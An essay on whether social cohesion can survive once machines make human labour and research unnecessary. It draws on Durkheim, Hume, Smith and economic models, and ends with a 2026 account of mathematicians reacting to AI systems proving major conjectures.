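# Can a society hold together when human work and thought are no longer needed?

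## What would it mean for people not to be needed, and for a society to hold together?

In a post-work society, machines would produce the goods and services that people live on, and few people or none would have to work. Economists and philosophers have discussed the idea for about a century, mostly as a problem of income, asking who would own the machines and how everyone else would get a share of what they make. With artificial intelligence (AI), machines might supply new knowledge as well. Work and research bring strangers into contact and give them a use for one another. Solving the problem of income would not settle whether people who no longer needed each other's labour or ideas would still trust each other, feel that they belong together and help when someone is in trouble.

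Some writers expect the ties between people to weaken once people no longer depend on one another, starting with those that sustain intellectual life. Others think that friendship, belonging and purpose never depended on being indispensable. Both sides tend to use "needed" and "hold together" loosely, and defining these terms resolves part of the disagreement.

### What social cohesion is and how researchers measure it

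Social scientists call the holding together of a society social cohesion. They have no agreed definition, but many start from the one that Chan, To and Chan proposed in 2006. Lalot, Abrams and colleagues (2021) quote it in *The social cohesion investment*, a study of British communities during the COVID-19 pandemic. It defines cohesion as attitudes and norms that include "trust, a sense of belonging and the willingness to participate and help", along with the behaviour that expresses them. The definition covers people's relations with one another and with their institutions, so a society is cohesive to the degree that its members trust both, feel they belong to it, and help and take part in it.

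Each of these parts has its own measure. The standard measure of trust between people is one question from the World Values Survey, an international polling programme. Respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you need to be very careful". The question does not specify who "most people" are. *The impact of a women-led community center on social cohesion in Tripoli*, a pilot trial in Lebanon, pairs it with a scale that has separate items on trust in people one meets for the first time, people of other religions and people of other nationalities.

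Surveys measure trust in institutions with different questions. For *Mapping Social Cohesion 2026*, O'Donnell, Falkiner and Prentice (2026) asked just over 10,000 Australian adults how often the federal government can be trusted to do the right thing. The share answering "almost always" or "most of the time" fell from 54% in 2020 to 31% in 2026. Belonging is harder to define, and surveys usually ask about the pride and attachment people feel towards their country or neighbourhood. Participation is the most concrete of the four because it consists of things people do. Lalot and colleagues list signing petitions, joining associations, donating and volunteering.

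The parts of cohesion do not always move together. According to the Scanlon Institute's *The glass half empty country*, Australia's main index of cohesion stayed at 78 from 2023 to 2025, while participation rose and belonging fell. In a society without work, people could similarly be active in their neighbourhoods but have little faith in the state, and a single score would not show the difference.

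Researchers also disagree about how much the definition should include. Moustakas (2023), in *Social Cohesion*, contrasts broad definitions, which include well-being and equal opportunity, with narrow ones, which keep to social relations, belonging and an orientation towards the common good. Policy documents mostly use broad definitions. Schiefer and van der Noll (2017), in *The essentials of social cohesion*, argue for a narrow one, treating inequality, shared values and quality of life as causes or effects of cohesion rather than parts of it. The narrow definition is clearly better for studying a society without work. If well-being counts as part of cohesion, then finding that people without jobs are unhappy would prove, by definition alone, that their society is losing cohesion.

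### Happiness and meaning are separate matters

Happiness and cohesion can diverge, so a contented population is not necessarily a cohesive one. In the Australian survey that found so little trust in government, 79% of adults said they had been happy or very happy over the past year. The Australian National University's *Australians less likely to trust each other than at any time* (2026) describes a June poll of more than 3,500 adults in which trust between people fell to its lowest level this decade while well-being remained stable but low. The two are still partly connected. O'Donnell and colleagues also found that Australians born between 1981 and 1996 were less likely to report being happy in 2026 (75%) than in 2014 (84%), and Moustakas cites a good deal of research in which stronger cohesion contributes to well-being.

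Meaning, the sense that one's life has a purpose, is different from life satisfaction. The economist Betsey Stevenson compares the two in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, using the Gallup World Poll. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at every intellectual task.) Average life satisfaction rises closely with the logarithm of national income per person, so equal percentage gains in income go with similar gains in satisfaction. But across 132 countries, people in poor nations were more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion seems to explain this, since earlier research by Oishi and Diener found that the negative link with income disappears after accounting for how religious a country is.

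Japanese government data from 2024 also show that *ikigai*, roughly "that which makes life worth living", is only weakly related to income and more closely related to volunteering and community life. These are correlations, and people with a strong sense of purpose may be more likely to volunteer in the first place. Still, the data give little reason to expect that wealth from machines would by itself supply meaning, even if it made people more satisfied.

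### Three ways of not being needed

People's work is not needed for survival when machines can provide food, shelter, energy and care without it. This is a technical condition that doesn't determine who receives the goods. Workers may still need a wage when no employer needs them, and a society could have the machines long before it shares what they produce.

People are not needed for intellectual progress when new theorems, medicines and explanations would arrive just as quickly if every human researcher stopped working. Only a small part of the population does research, so few people would lose directly. The indirect effects could reach further, because schools, universities and professions rest on the assumption that somebody has to know things.

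The most extreme case is the post-instrumental condition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores in *Deep Utopia*. In it, no practical result depends on human effort, whether in farming and physics or in bringing up a child and settling a quarrel between neighbours. This condition may be impossible to reach in full. If a patient wants another human being at the bedside, for example, a machine cannot provide that, however well it nurses.

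As of December 2026, the world is much closer to some of these than to others. AI systems have this year proved leading open conjectures, some of them with very little human help, so pure mathematics is well on the way to being done without people. In sciences that depend on laboratories and patients, people still do much of the work. Survival also still depends on human work, since most people work for a living and supplies of food and nursing care would fail within days if they all stopped. No society is in the post-instrumental condition.

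### Would machines that do everything better leave people anything to do?

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that some work could remain for people even after machines outperform them at every task, and he gives three limits on how far machines would replace people.

Susskind calls one of them the general equilibrium limit. It concerns what happens after wages and the price of machines have adjusted to each other, and it relies on a distinction from the theory of trade. A producer has an *absolute* advantage in a task if it gets more done per hour than another producer. It has a *comparative* advantage if it gives up less of something else in order to do the task. Suppose that a machine and a person can each either write reports or cook:

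| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine has the absolute advantage in both tasks. The person has the comparative advantage in cooking, because in the time it takes to cook a meal, the person could write only half a report, while the machine could write five. If the person cooks for ten hours, the machine can spend one hour less cooking and write reports instead. Compared with leaving the person idle, this produces the same number of meals and 100 more reports.

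This guarantees little, as the same figures show. Ten hours of human cooking replace one hour of machine time, so no employer has a reason to pay the person more than a tenth of the hourly price of a machine. If a machine costs 50 dollars an hour, the hourly wage can be at most 5 dollars. If machines multiply and their price falls to 1 dollar, the wage can be at most 10 cents, whatever has happened to rents. Korinek (2024) notes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that horses have always had a comparative advantage in something, yet the combustion engine destroyed much of their economic value. Susskind also accepts that tasks may remain without paying enough to live on. Such tasks may fall well short of making anyone *needed* too, since in the example a person's whole working day replaces only about one hour of machine time.

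The preference limit is more promising in this respect. People sometimes care who does a thing as well as how well it turns out, which makes the human being part of the product. They admire a painting partly because a person painted it, they watch athletes to see people push against human limits, and when they suffer they may want someone who feels for them as well as recognises their symptoms.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas builds a forecast on this limit. Imas uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where human involvement is part of a good's value, including nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality and craft as well as the arts. Imas expects that as machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people will become richer in real terms and spend more on such services. The forecast is limited to rich countries, and Imas allows that labour's share of total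 income may still fall. The economist Philip Trammell replied that even this forecast neglects the new products that technology keeps bringing. Trammell pointed out that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend a share close to zero on human performers, presumably because there are now so many other things to buy.

Trammell's objection is about how much money would flow to human work. Imas's evidence for the preference itself raises a further problem for social cohesion. In one experiment, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. In another, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made art print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. These results suggest that demand for human work will last, but they largely measure a taste for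 having what other people cannot have. A job that exists to satisfy that taste provides a wage, but it is far from obvious that it builds trust between the buyer, the maker and those who go without. Jobs in care and teaching seem more likely to build trust.

Susskind's moral limit covers tasks that people believe a human *ought* to perform, such as sentencing a defendant or deciding to fire a weapon. Some people think only a person can bear responsibility for such a decision, while others see a kind of solidarity in one human judging another. Susskind thinks this limit is firm only for those who would refuse the machine however good its decisions became. Anyone who gives weight to results will at some point find the machine's results good enough to accept its decisions. The preference limit has a similar weakness, because tastes change and a generation brought up with machine doctors may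 not miss human ones.

### An old worry and two answers

The British economist John Maynard Keynes described an early version of the problem in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and the struggle for subsistence would be nearly over. Because evolution and custom had fitted people for that struggle, he feared that its end would bring something like a general nervous breakdown. He thought such breakdowns were already common among the wives of well-to-do men, who had lost their traditional tasks because of their wealth. As a partial remedy, he proposed sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week. Incomes have since grown roughly as he forecast, but working hours have fallen much less than he proposed. Keynes saw the difficulty mainly as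 one of personal habit and did not consider that machines might take over the science too. The present dispute is about the ties between people, and it has two main positions.

On the pessimistic view, goodwill between strangers fades unless something sustains it, and until now mutual need has done so. People learn to trust those they have to deal with, earn respect by doing what others cannot do for themselves, and have leverage over the powerful because the powerful need their work. Autor and Thompson, as Imas reports their argument, warn that if human expertise lost its value, society would have to maintain social organisation and democratic stability without the labour market that has historically supported them. An income paid to everyone would replace wages, but not the trust, respect and leverage that come from being needed. Human research would decline too, since few people will spend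 ten years learning to find what a machine can give them in a minute. Throughout this decline, people could remain comfortable and satisfied in their private lives while having less and less to do with one another.

On the optimistic view, people trade because they need each other, but need explains very little about why they love, worship, make friends or sit with the dying. Infants and the very old contribute almost nothing that a market would pay for, yet nobody concludes that they don't belong. Paid work became a main source of dignity only recently. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier describes life organised around relationships as the most common form of society in human history, though she criticises such societies as narrow and conformist. Curiosity is older than the research profession and does not depend on being the first to discover something. If machines take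 over the work, people will have more time for the relationships they would have chosen anyway.

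## Are people bound together by needing one another?

The pessimistic view relies on the general claim that people who depend on each other for practical things come to trust each other and feel obliged to each other. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim gave this claim its classic form in his 1893 dissertation, *The Division of Labour in Society*. He wanted to know how people in industrial countries could become more independent in their beliefs and habits while depending on society for nearly everything they used. He concluded that the bond between them had changed.

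### Solidarity from likeness and from specialisation

Durkheim, in *Division of Labor, Book 1*, argued that the older kind of bond comes from likeness. The members of a clan share a religion, customs and often property, and each belongs to the group by believing and feeling what the others do. When someone violates a shared belief, everyone takes offence and the group punishes the offender. Durkheim called this mechanical solidarity because he thought it resembled how the particles of a lifeless object hold together, with none of them moving by itself. The bond is strongest when shared beliefs fill a person's whole mind, so individuality shrinks as the bond grows.

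Specialisation produces a different bond. A baker who does nothing but bake needs farmers, builders and doctors, and they need bread. Each does work that the others don't control, which leaves room for an individual personality, but none could live for long without the rest. Durkheim called this organic solidarity, because the organs of a body also differ and depend on one another. He thought it had been displacing mechanical solidarity throughout history, though no society had completed the change.

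Durkheim applied the idea to friendship as well as to trade. People like those who resemble them, but they also look for qualities they lack, so a theorist may be drawn to practical people and a timid person to a bold one. In a small group of friends, one urges the others on, another consoles and another gives advice. He saw this as a division of labour too, and thought its practical benefits mattered far less than the attachment it created.

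But Durkheim thought exchange alone was not enough. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer had argued that industrial society holds together through the contracts people make in their own interest. Durkheim replied that self-interest ties people only while a deal lasts, and can later make them enemies. He thought lasting bonds come from the rights and duties that develop through regular dealings, such as what an employer owes a worker beyond the wage. On this account, need brings people together often enough for duties to form, and the duties then keep them together. Durkheim doubted that the state could replace these bonds, because it is too remote from people's daily lives. He wanted smaller groups between the individual and the state, and expected occupational associations to fill that role.

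Durkheim, in *Division of Labor, Book 3*, described how specialisation can fail to produce solidarity. One failure is anomie, a lack of rules. In the nineteenth century, markets spread across the world faster than rules for them could develop. Producers could no longer see their whole market, which led to repeated economic crises. Employers and workers, who had once lived side by side, fought over obligations that nobody had settled. Another failure, the forced division of labour, occurs when rules exist but are unjust. Class or inherited wealth keeps people out of work they could do well, and those who have to take what remains resent it. Durkheim concluded that modern societies need justice in the way that older ones needed a common faith.

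Durkheim also described a failure that he did not name, in which people have too little to do. When the jobs in a business don't fill the workers' time, the jobs fit together badly and the workers stop noticing that they rely on one another. He explained this with an example from Spencer. A person who stops breathing is in great distress within seconds because the heart and lungs depend closely on each other. A frog can go without breathing for much longer because it also takes in oxygen through its skin, so its other organs depend less on its lungs. A capable machine would likewise give every person an alternative to relying on others.

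### What happens when everyone has a fallback?

Suppose people can get bread, medical care, advice and perhaps even consolation from machines. They will depend on the machines, but the machines won't need anything that people can make. If Durkheim was right, people will then deal with each other less often and form fewer of the duties that come from regular dealings. Occupational associations will lose their purpose. People will have in common only some beliefs and the state that pays them all an income. Durkheim thought modern people would always share at least one belief, respect for the dignity of the individual, but he considered this a weak bond for a large and varied society.

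The Scottish philosopher David Hume had earlier explained how need can lead people to treat each other reliably even when they feel no affection for each other. Berry (2017), in *Better than a Rope of Sand*, quotes his account of why one person does another a service: "I foresee that he will return my service in expectation of another". Each helps now so that the other will keep helping. The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how a fallback changes this arrangement.

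Two neighbours can do each other a favour in every round, say once a month. With each favour, the giver loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*. If either neighbour takes a favour and fails to return it, the other ends the relationship for good, and both then turn to a machine, which is worth *v* a round to each of them. The weight a person gives the next round compared with the present one is *δ* (delta). It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for patient people and for people who expect to go on meeting.

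A neighbour who always helps gets *b* − *c* in every round. One who cheats gets *b* once and *v* in every round after that. Adding up all the rounds, with each weighted by *δ* relative to the one before, helping is at least as good as cheating if

(*b* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *b* + *δv* / (1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ *c* / (*b* − *v*).

With *b* = 10 and *c* = 3, the threshold rises as the machine improves:

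| Value of the machine (*v*) | What a neighbour gains each round by cooperating instead of using the machine | Lowest *δ* at which cooperation lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |

A machine half as useful as a neighbour's favour doubles the weight that people must place on the future for cooperation to last. At *v* = 7 the threshold is 1, and anyone who prefers the present even slightly falls short of it. The machine is still less useful than the neighbour, who provides 10, but people can use it without owing a favour in return. Cooperation can therefore break down well before machines do everything as well as people.

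The main weakness of this example is that the neighbours care only about favours. Suppose they also enjoy each other's company, which is worth 4 a round to each and would be lost if the relationship ended. The threshold at *v* = 7 then falls from 1 to 3/7, or about 0.43. Company that no machine can replace would therefore help keep the neighbours exchanging favours too.

Reputation is missing too. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who breaks the rules whenever it seems safe, and pointed out that he risks losing everybody's trust, including that of people he never cheated. Reputation could keep neighbours cooperating when they would otherwise cheat, although losing everybody's help is also a milder punishment when a machine can help instead.

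Finally, the neighbours lose nothing material if they stop dealing with each other when *v* = 7. Society loses something only if their dealings also had side effects, such as making them more willing to trust other people. Durkheim believed in these side effects, but the arithmetic cannot show that they exist.

### How good is the evidence?

Durkheim's own evidence is poor. He could not observe solidarity directly, so he used law as a measure. He treated repressive law, which punishes offenders, as a sign of solidarity from likeness, and restitutive law, which makes people repair a loss or a broken contract, as a sign of solidarity from specialisation. He argued that restitutive law had grown relative to repressive law, but anthropologists of law have criticised the facts he used. He also relied on travellers' reports and skull measurements to argue that the members of early societies were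 nearly identical, and nobody should accept that evidence today. Even with better data, the amount of contract law would be a doubtful measure of cohesion, because people who distrust each other may want more of it.

Modern surveys count against a simple version of the theory, in which interdependence guarantees trust. Australians still work in highly specialised jobs and depend on strangers for almost everything, yet they have come to trust one another less. Durkheim could answer that such a society suffers from anomie or injustice, and that only a healthy division of labour produces solidarity. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender can call any interdependent society with low trust unhealthy.

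An experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif comes closer to a test. In 1954 Sherif's team took 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups. Sherif writes in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that each group first formed separately, and the researchers then brought the two together in competitive and frustrating situations. The boys came to dislike the other group so much that they avoided it even during pleasant activities. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) report in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* that the groups had repeatedly shown hostility in words and actions by the time the last stage began.

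In that stage the researchers introduced superordinate goals, which both groups shared and neither could reach alone. In one case, according to the science-video publisher JoVE, the camp truck was stuck and all the boys had to pull it to get it started. Hostility declined over a series of such tasks, and the boys went home on one bus.

The result supports Durkheim on one point, since needing each other's help improved relations between enemies. PsyBlog's *What The Robbers Cave Experiment Reveals About Group Behaviour* notes that critics have objected to both the ethics and the methods of the study. The design calls for caution because the researchers had stirred up the hostility they later reduced, there were few boys, and there was no second camp where hostile groups spent the same days together without common tasks. The experiment also dealt with repairing a conflict, so it did not test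 the pessimists' prediction that people on good terms drift apart when they stop needing each other.

The camp experiment offers optimists some encouragement, because the researchers had arranged the difficulties themselves. People who no longer have to work could likewise set themselves tasks that require many people. The boys, though, had no machine to move the truck for them. Adults who knew they had one might still enjoy pulling, but they would have less reason to ask a group they disliked to join them.

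Friendships sealed by ritual often served an urgent purpose as well, so they cannot show how long ritual would have held people together without need. The sociologist Allan Silver (1989), in *Friendship and trust as moral ideals*, discusses blood-brotherhood and other ceremonial friendships found in many societies. When an anthropologist asked members of one people in the Philippines why they had no friends outside their own communities, they answered, "because I have no enemies". Friends were allies, so a person without enemies did not need any.

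Durkheim's theory allows for a society whose members stay together because they are alike, even if they need one another little. Such a society would press everyone to be the same, as he thought clans did. Collier fears something similar, arguing from several historical communities that people who get their dignity from belonging to a group start to police who may join it. Likeness may therefore hold each group together but weaken the ties between groups.

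### Friendship when people need each other less

Some founders of modern social thought believed that personal ties improve when people need one another less. Collier attributes this view to Hume and two other eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, Adam Smith and Adam Ferguson. In their account, before impersonal markets and public offices existed, people could survive only with the help of kin and allies, so every personal relationship was also a transaction. Once people could support themselves by their own work, they could choose friends based on what Smith called natural sympathy.

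Silver sets this view in a long history. In *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French epic, the hero mourns a companion who was brave and completely reliable in battle. Their friendship consisted largely of what each did for the other. English nobles in the sixteenth century still needed loyal allies, but the feudal obligations that had secured loyalty were weakening. Writers of the period praised faithful friends extravagantly and worried constantly about false ones, such as Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*. People could regard friendship as something private, with no purpose outside itself, only after courts, markets and salaried officials had taken over protection and advancement. In the modern ideal, friends do not keep a careful account of favours.

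Smith illustrated this last point with a loan. Someone whose friend once lent them money cannot work out from any general rule how much to lend in return, when, or for how long. Depending on the circumstances, they may refuse to lend a halfpenny and still be perfectly grateful, or lend ten times the original sum and still be ungrateful. So Smith, though known for explaining market exchange, denied that friendship works the same way.

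Silver also draws on two studies of poor Black Americans who had little access to steady jobs or other impersonal sources of support. Elliot Liebow's *Tally's Corner* (1967) describes men in Washington, DC, who relied on friends for everyday necessities. They made generous promises to each other and publicly declared some friends to be brothers. But these friendships often failed under heavy demands, and each man was ultimately prepared to look after himself alone. A woman in a Midwestern city told the anthropologist Carol Stack that she stopped giving to any friend who gave nothing back. Silver finds much the same mixture of high ideals and distrust among Renaissance aristocrats, so he does not blame poverty as such. He thinks this mixture arises wherever people have to rely on friends for what others get from institutions.

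Scarcity probably matters more than Silver allows, as the example of the two neighbours shows. A favour is a bigger sacrifice for someone who has very little. If the helper gives up 8 instead of 3 and there is no machine, the threshold for cooperation rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so people can need each other badly and still let each other down. Machines that made everyone rich would make helping a smaller sacrifice, but they would also raise the value of the fallback. If the helper gives up 1 and the machine is worth 5, the threshold is 0.2, lower than in the original case without a machine. Abundance could therefore make people more helpful until the machines became nearly as good as the neighbours.

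Smith seems to have expected something like the first of these effects. *Adam Smith and Sociology* contrasts him with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that modern society's vanity and hypocrisy reduced fellow feeling. Smith held that poverty limits people's ability to enter into others' feelings and that commercial society increases that ability.

Scholars disagree about how warm the resulting friendships were supposed to be. Hill and McCarthy (2004), in *On friendship and neccessitudo in Adam Smith*, dispute Silver's reading and argue that the society of strangers Smith described encourages cool rather than warm friendship. Ferguson is also only a partial ally for this side. He believed that affection differs from self-interest, and in a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Adam Ferguson on Love, Self-Interest, and Pleasure* he wrote that love brings pleasures "unknown to those who are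 guided by mere considerations of interest". But Ferguson also attacked commercial society for making people passive and isolated, and Berry counts him among its critics.

Smith saw that some ties would not survive. *Friendship in Commercial Society Revisited* (2015) describes him as exploring the void left when the solidarity of extended families becomes obsolete. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, he observed that distant relatives stay together where they need each other for defence. Where the law protects everyone, they separate, and after a few generations they no longer care about one another or remember that they are related. The Scottish clans lost a bond when their members no longer needed each other for defence, much as Durkheim's theory would predict.

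A larger problem for the optimists is that commercial society did not make people independent of each other. Silver adopts a test from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, by which a relationship is personal to the extent that replacing one of the people in it would make a difference. By this test, markets and courts freed people from depending on particular others. A customer who quarrels with one butcher can go to the next, but still needs some butcher, and butchers still need customers. Machines could remove this general need too, and the history of friendship since the eighteenth century contains no example of that.

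Smith and Hume gave mutual need an important place in public life. The clergyman John Brown had complained in 1758 that a chain of self-interest was no better than a rope of sand. Berry reconstructs the answer Smith and Hume could have given him. People who specialise have to rely on strangers, and they can because dishonest traders lose business and courts enforce contracts. Smith thought a nation of merchants would make honesty and punctuality fashionable. People could not rely on generosity in the same way, since anyone is free to withhold it and people disagree about who deserves it.

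In a passage quoted in The Common Reader's *Adam Smith's Burkean view of social cohesion*, Smith wrote that a society flourishes when its members give each other the help they need out of love and friendship, and that it can survive, though less happily, when they help each other without affection. In a society without work, strangers at least would no longer need each other's help, so affection alone would have to hold them together. Neither Smith's argument nor Silver's history covers that case.

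### Which parts of cohesion depend on need

Close friendship seems to depend least on practical need. Silver's evidence suggests that heavy need often damages it, and people who enjoy each other's company have a reason to stay in touch whatever machines can do. Looser ties seem less likely to last. Many people know their colleagues, clients and more distant relatives only because of some practical connection, and Smith's account of the clans suggests that such ties fade once the connection ends.

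Belonging can rest on shared beliefs and customs, so it could survive in a society without work. But people might feel they belonged to a small group and not to the whole society. In the Robbers Cave experiment, two groups of boys with no earlier quarrel quickly became enemies when they competed, and grew friendlier when they had to work together on common tasks. Such tasks would be harder to find if machines could perform them all.

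People need occasions to help one another and take part in community life. They may still be willing to help a neighbour who is ill, but if a machine has already brought the medicine and cooked the meal, they can offer only company. Company may be what the neighbour wants most, but people would still have fewer reasons to knock on the door of someone they hardly know, and community projects would attract mainly those who enjoy them.

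Trust in institutions probably depends more on fairness than on mutual need, as Durkheim's account of the forced division of labour implies. Need may still matter indirectly, if depending on people's work leads rulers to treat them fairly.

Trust between strangers is the bond most at risk if people stop needing one another. Hume and Smith both thought it came from repeated dealings in which each side had something to lose, and machines would remove many of those dealings. Trust could decline slowly, because courts would still punish fraud and parents would still teach their children to be honest long after most trade between people had ended.

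## What happened to mathematicians when machines began to prove the theorems?

Research mathematicians come closest to a real test of these arguments. Many are strangers to each other, yet they rely on one another for ideas, checking and recognition. In 2026 machines made their main product, the proved theorem, easy to produce. The test is only partial, because mathematicians still have salaries and students and live in an economy that runs on human work. It also covers only May to early December.

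### From the unit distance problem to the Riemann hypothesis

*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) begins its chronology in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture on the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI announced ten more advances in mathematics and computer science.

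A less famous experiment in July affected ordinary careers more directly because it involved the kind of specialised paper that makes up most published mathematics. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in combinatorics and, before releasing it, gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Without access to Cheng's paper, Danus found an equivalent proof and wrote its own paper.

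On September 8 OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the Millennium Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) estimated that the computing cost 15 million dollars or more and doubted that any human had yet read and understood all 166 pages. A dispute over credit started immediately. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described the part he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had played, and his account differed substantially from OpenAI's.

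On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Such a low success rate would matter much more to a person who had staked a career on one problem than to a company that can try them all.

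On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof while Alpöge guided the approach. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a central problem about the limits of algebraic computation. That day three computer scientists also posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife had spent about two years on the network problem.

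### What a theorem was worth

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight bitterly over who was first because anyone may use a published result, which leaves the discoverer with little except recognition. Under the priority rule, that recognition goes to whoever makes the discovery first, and someone who finds the same thing a month later gets little or nothing.

The philosopher Michael Strevens defended this rule in 2003. A second discovery of the same fact adds almost nothing to what society knows, so rewarding it would encourage people to duplicate work. And since latecomers get nothing, some researchers will leave a crowded approach for a less promising one where they have a better chance of being first. This spreads effort over more approaches than if everyone chose the most promising one.

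A machine changes these incentives. Suppose that a mathematician needs *T* years to solve a problem, and that each year there is a chance *p* that a rival solves it first. The chance of winning is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, or (1 − *p*)^*T*. The figures below are invented:

| Chance each year that a rival solves the problem | Chance of winning with a 3-year project | Chance of winning with a 10-year project |
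|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 60% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

Competition from machines discourages long projects most. A mathematician who expects a machine to solve a problem first has less reason to start on it, even if machines haven't solved anything yet. Moving to a less crowded problem also helps less than it used to, because a machine can work on thousands of problems at once.

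Hard theorems also helped mathematicians decide whom to hire and respect. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis compares the solution of a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof, something very hard to produce that others can check. A hiring committee that knew nothing about a candidate could conclude from such a theorem that the candidate had probably had a new idea. Bessis thinks this made mathematics unusually meritocratic and protected it from nepotism.

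Bessis argues that this harmed the field. Mathematicians build concepts as well as prove theorems, and the concepts are often the harder part. But nobody can measure the worth of a definition objectively, so the profession awarded posts and honours for theorems. Under its unwritten code, definitions earned no credit and explaining other people's work counted against you. Bessis became well known for proving a classical conjecture, and he credits the success to a definition in an earlier preprint that he never submitted to a journal. The arrangement worked as long as the people who proved the big theorems were usually the ones who had built the concepts. An AI system can prove a theorem without producing any idea that people can use, and under the old code the proof would still get the credit.

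One of his examples comes from early 2026. A group of mathematicians had spent years translating Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They wanted clear, reusable definitions that others could build on. The company Math Inc. drew on their progress to produce 200,000 lines of its own, which were correct but very hard for people to read. The mathematicians' slower work was still worth doing, but they could no longer get the recognition for being first. Bessis had seen the same thing happen without AI. He once announced a theorem on the last slide of a talk but never wrote out the proof, and he believes the announcement removed everyone else's reason to write one.

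Bessis bases his picture of the profession largely on his own career and on remarks by famous mathematicians. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay had not noticed colleagues clinging to any such code, and thought they valued what a person brings to their intellectual community. The code may be strongest at the universities where people compete to settle old conjectures. Bessis also imagined an AI company producing an unreadable two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year or so, though he did not expect exactly that to happen. The actual proof came within months and had 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version appeared five days later, so the length of machine proofs, at least, may be a temporary problem.

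The mathematician Michael Harris has described a loss that a better system of credit would not repair. He regards mathematical research as a rare case of unalienated labour. The idea comes from Karl Marx, who thought wage workers become estranged from their work because someone else decides what they make, how they make it and what happens to it afterwards. Mathematicians choose their own problems, work in their own way and put their names to the results.

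Some answers that Brandenberger and colleagues collected from graduate students and postdocs fit this description. One respondent did not enjoy the "maximum AI" version of mathematics and might prefer to leave if that became the job. Another had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI, and said they were good for a CV, "but I am not proud of them". Still, Harris's account fits a tenured professor better than a postdoc on a short contract. Lance Fortnow, a theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, notes in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that young researchers had long been cutting their work into the smallest pieces that a conference would accept.

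### Grief and refusal

A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson wrote that he expected to prove any future theorems for enjoyment or to teach somebody something, rather than "because I'm actually needed to prove it". He had no idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said after the October release that he had cried and woken his daughter. Thompson (2026) quotes him in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*: "They have annihilated my field of research". Thompson also interviewed Steven Strogatz of Cornell University, who had cried while talking to another reporter. Strogatz felt exhilarated on some days and disoriented on others. To explain the grief, he cited a letter in which Archimedes told a fellow mathematician that others would discover theorems Archimedes had not found. Strogatz felt that Archimedes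 was writing to people like him and leaving them something to do.

This is a problem for the optimistic view that the ties people care about don't depend on being needed. Strogatz felt tied to Archimedes, who died more than two thousand years ago, partly because Archimedes had left problems for later people to solve. If a machine solved those problems first, curiosity and love of the subject would survive, but that tie might not. However, Strogatz was speaking within weeks of a shock, and people often adjust to losses that at first seem unbearable.

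Others were angry. Two days after the September announcement, Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told some 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley that their profession might soon disappear. The audience interrupted every slide with questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). In France, Madore was gentler in *Letter to a worried student* (2026) but promised nothing. He admitted that mathematicians were extremely concerned and were all wondering where they were headed.

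Jacob Tsimerman had already acted on his own forecast. He stopped taking graduate students because he could not see how to guarantee them a research career. When he received the Fields Medal in July, he announced he would take leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Weinreich, who tells this story, starts from much the same facts but concludes that mathematicians should refuse AI altogether.

Weinreich argues mainly from the purpose of a paper, which is to certify that its author practised mathematics and came to understand something fully. People reach that understanding largely by writing. Someone who passes on a machine's proof resembles a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but the result is no evidence of the novice's skill. Weinreich also warns that universities have little reason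 to pay a professor to type prompts.

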